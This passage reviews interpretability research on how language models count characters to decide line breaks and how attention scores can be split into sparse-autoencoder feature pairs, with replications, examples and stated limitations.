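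*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) traces how a large language model decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. In the main example, lines are limited to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model correctly starts a new line.

They wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the residual-stream vectors after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. Ten learned features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one is active at counts of about 35 to 55 and another at about 45 to 65.

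Representing numbers along a curve lets an attention head compare them in a way that a straight line does not. In one dimension, the attention score is proportional to the character count times the line width. A line of text with 45 characters would therefore score higher against a width of 80 (3,600) than against a width of 50 (2,250), although it is nearly full only at a width of 50.

In a simple example, the character counts and line widths lie on a circle, spaced 2 degrees per character, and the head rotates each count forward by 5 characters. A count of 45 then points in the same direction as a width of 50, with a cosine of 1. Its cosine with a width of 80 is only 0.5, but a count of 75 matches that width exactly. The head responds to the difference between the count and the width, so it can detect the end of a line of any width.

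The model's curve uses more than two dimensions because it has to keep 150 counts apart. Gurnee and colleagues simulated points that attract their near neighbours and repel all the others, and found that packing them into a few dimensions produces ripples like those in the model's curve. They mention GPT-2's position vectors as an early example of such a shape. The same packing may therefore explain the helix, for which Yedidia had no explanation.

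### Turning the count towards the width

Each line-break token encodes the width of the line it ends. Gurnee and colleagues describe "boundary heads", which compare the character count in the current token's query with the width in an earlier line break's key. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between count and width vectors is at most about 0.25, and it is highest when the two numbers are equal. After a boundary head applies its query and key weights, each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such structure.

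A change of basis inside the head could alter these cosines without changing the head's attention, so the attention weights are better evidence. On wrapped text, attention to the line break rises and falls with the number of characters remaining, as the weights predict.

A single boundary head cannot measure how many characters are left, because its outputs for 5 and 17 are similar. The model uses about three such heads in the same layer, and each turns the curve by a different amount and peaks at a different distance. Each head's output lies nearly on a line, but together the outputs trace a two-dimensional curve that separates all the distances. Luger and colleagues do not count this as attention superposition, because each head can be understood on its own.

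The character count also comes from several heads. Five important ones in the first layer attend to the last line break at the start of a line, then shift their attention to recent tokens. One stays on the line break for about four tokens, adding evidence for a count of 5 to 20. Once this head no longer attends to the line break at all, the line is probably about eight tokens long, so the head adds evidence for a count of about 40. It then adjusts this estimate for the lengths of the tokens it attends to. The line break acts like an attention sink, except that the amount of attention it receives indicates how long the line is so far.

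The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary along roughly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this boundary ranks a place that needs a line break above one that doesn't 91% of the time. Some errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

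### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the count subspace from an early layer substantially hurt performance only when the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, they also replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for other counts. Doing this in only the six plotted dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement in the two dimensions that represent the characters remaining had the same effect.

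These tests confirm that the count matters, but they don't isolate the effect of the rotation, because many later parts of the model can read the same vector. A more specific test would rotate a boundary head's queries forward by the equivalent of five characters. Its attention to the line break should then peak five characters earlier.

Another test was whether inserting the string "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt would disrupt the counting heads. In file comparisons, "@@" can mark a place where the count should restart, and heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attend to "@@" instead. The insertion drew some of their attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one.

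Gurnee and colleagues then tried inserting 180 two-character strings. The line break had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion, and most strings lowered it only moderately. A few, mostly strings related to code or used as separators, lowered it much more. Strings that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to lower the probability more. This supports the claim that these heads matter, although the idea of trying "@@" came from looking at the heads on other text, not from the shape of the curve.

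The explanation doesn't cover how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it handles documents whose width changes, or what it does when the next word has several tokens.

### The same curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the counting curve in open-weight models. It wrapped 1,000 documents to a width of 150 characters, checked whether each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes to recover the count at each layer.

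| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² for the count | Layer | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |

The models that predicted line breaks well had smooth curves, while GPT-2's curve was less regular. Size does not explain the difference, because GPT-2 XL did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more. The layer where the count was easiest to recover came later than Gurnee and colleagues had reported, and it was never one of the first two.

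T-Tech's results replicate the curve but not the rotation, since T-Tech did not examine boundary heads or intervene on the models. T-Tech also used a single line width of 150 characters, so the number of characters used determines the number remaining, and a probe cannot tell which of the two a model represents. In the three models with the most regular curves, a full turn takes about 155 characters, close to the line width, so the shape may partly reflect the range of counts in the test.

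### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A count can be plotted along a curve because the analyst knows the order of the numbers. Many properties have no such order, and the analyst may not know which ones matter. Kamath and colleagues instead start from features that a sparse autoencoder has learned from the residual stream. The autoencoder approximates each vector as a constant bias plus a sum of active features, which leaves an error:

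$$x_i = b + \sum_m a_m(i)\, f_m + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $f_m$ is the direction of feature $m$ and $a_m(i)$ is its strength at position $i$. Writing $W$ for the query-key matrix and substituting this into the score gives

$$\sqrt{d}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a_m(i)\, a_n(j)\, f_m^\top W f_n \;+\; B_{ij} \;+\; E_{ij}$$

$$B_{ij} = \sum_m a_m(i)\, f_m^\top W b + \sum_n a_n(j)\, b^\top W f_n + b^\top W b$$

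$$E_{ij} = \varepsilon_i^\top W x_j + (x_i - \varepsilon_i)^\top W \varepsilon_j$$

The first sum has one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. $B_{ij}$ contains the terms that involve the bias but no error, and $E_{ij}$ contains all terms that involve an error. Together they equal the exact score, provided that the features first pass through a linear approximation of any normalisation step.

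The numbers below are invented to show how to read such a list. In this example, a text mentions both Aunt Sally and a neighbour called Tom, and the current token is a second "Aunt". Each term is already divided by $\sqrt{d}$.

| Query part and key part | "Sally" | "Tom" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt or uncle's name, aunt or uncle's name | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Bias, any name | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Aunt or uncle's name, bias | 2 | 2 | 0 |
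| Terms with an error | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The two bias rows make up half of the score for "Sally" but none of its lead over "Tom". The general preference for names still helps "Sally" against words that aren't names. The third row adds the same amount to every key, so it cannot affect attention, apart from any effect of normalisation. A list of the largest terms for one key can therefore include terms that had no effect on whether that key was selected.

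Subtracting one key's terms from another's, as in the last column, explains why one key scored higher than the other. In a long text, someone still has to find the important competing keys by hand.

The expansion also assumes a fixed query-key matrix, but rotary heads use a different one for each distance between tokens. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* proposes a way to keep one fixed matrix at the core of the calculation when a head has biases, rotary positions or both.

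*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do? (2026)* works from the weights without running the model on text. It computes a score for every pair of learned features in a head, then applies a softmax across all the key features. This can find features that attract attention from many queries. But the softmax normalizes over every feature in the dictionary, including those that would never occur in the same text, so its outputs do not predict real attention.

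### Names, answers and bananas

In "Aunt Sally … Aunt", suppressing the feature for aunts' and uncles' names in the keys stopped Claude Haiku 3.5 from repeating "Sally", as described earlier. The feature pairs also show how "Sally" came to hold information about "Aunt". An earlier group of heads attends from "Sally" to the word before it, mainly because a query feature for first names matches a key feature for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". These heads seem to match content, unlike GPT-2 small's previous-token heads, which select by position. Kamath and colleagues did not study the role of position, which would matter in a text with several titles because "Sally" should attend to the nearest one.

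In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, the match on "Mary" and the match on the names of aunts and uncles hardly interact. One query direction and one key direction could not reproduce this, so the head needs at least two dimensions for these matches alone.

In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model attends to answer B, 1945. The keys of that answer contain a feature for correct answers, which matches both the query's bias and a query feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The bias makes the heads attend to correct answers by default, and the query feature strengthens this effect.

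To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the correct-answer feature in the keys of B and added it to those of A or C, which changed the model's answer. The tests support the account of how the heads choose an answer, but they do not explain how the model recognises that 1945 is correct. The researchers could not trace that step further because the error terms hide the information arriving from other tokens.

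Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found that one set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they don't. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of that.

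The difference is partly visible in the query-key matrices. If such a matrix multiplied every vector by a positive number, a token would score highly with tokens like itself. If the number were negative, it would score low with them. Real matrices are more complicated, but their eigenvalues tend to be positive in heads that respond to a match and negative in heads that respond to a mismatch.

Kamath and colleagues suppressed a feature for yellow in the queries of these heads and added one for red. The first set of heads then attended less to "banana", the second set attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, where the relevant query feature responds to numbers separated by 5. So they can compare more than colours, although nobody has established which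 other properties this includes.

In a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit", suppressing a query feature for opposites made the model produce synonyms instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training (2025)* provides some support for this case with another method, which retrains a model so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. In a similar prompt, just five query-key pairs in late layers carried 80% of the influence of "large" on the prediction "small". Features for "opposite" and "large" influenced the keys most.

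### Chosen prompts and ordinary text

Both the counting study and the feature-pair study depended on learned features. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain line breaks with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. Using the features, they separated the count from the width, which they had not thought to do before, and found unexpectedly that the width appeared only at line breaks. But the features' examples in ordinary text looked only vaguely related to line breaks, and the features' roles became clear only on specially wrapped text.

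A dictionary of features also breaks a simple object into many pieces. Ten features and their interactions describe the counting curve accurately, but the rotation is much easier to understand. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve because they could sort the vectors by a known number. They had no automatic method for finding such shapes, and they used only the features for the more semantic steps.

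*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* used contrasts to locate categories and object-box pairs in Llama and Qwen. This method doesn't require a trained dictionary, but someone has to specify the properties in advance.

The reliance on single prompts is a more serious limitation. Kamath and colleagues label heads by what they do in one prompt and do not expect those labels to cover everything the heads do. In later work on the same model, Luger and colleagues found that one line-width head also has unrelated functions, and that the head that selects multiple-choice answers probably has a broader function. The Anthropic studies also share a model and several researchers, so they are not fully independent evidence about large models.

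Luger and colleagues found a particularly clear gap between chosen and ordinary inputs in a head that attends between places that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The geometry fits this result. After subtracting the average query and the average key, a country's query has a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.17. The head's weights reverse this relationship, so a country's own cities get lower scores than the foreign city.

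The same head is much harder to explain on ordinary text. Some of its strongest examples don't involve places, and in others it attends between places in the same region. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of what the head does, even for places.
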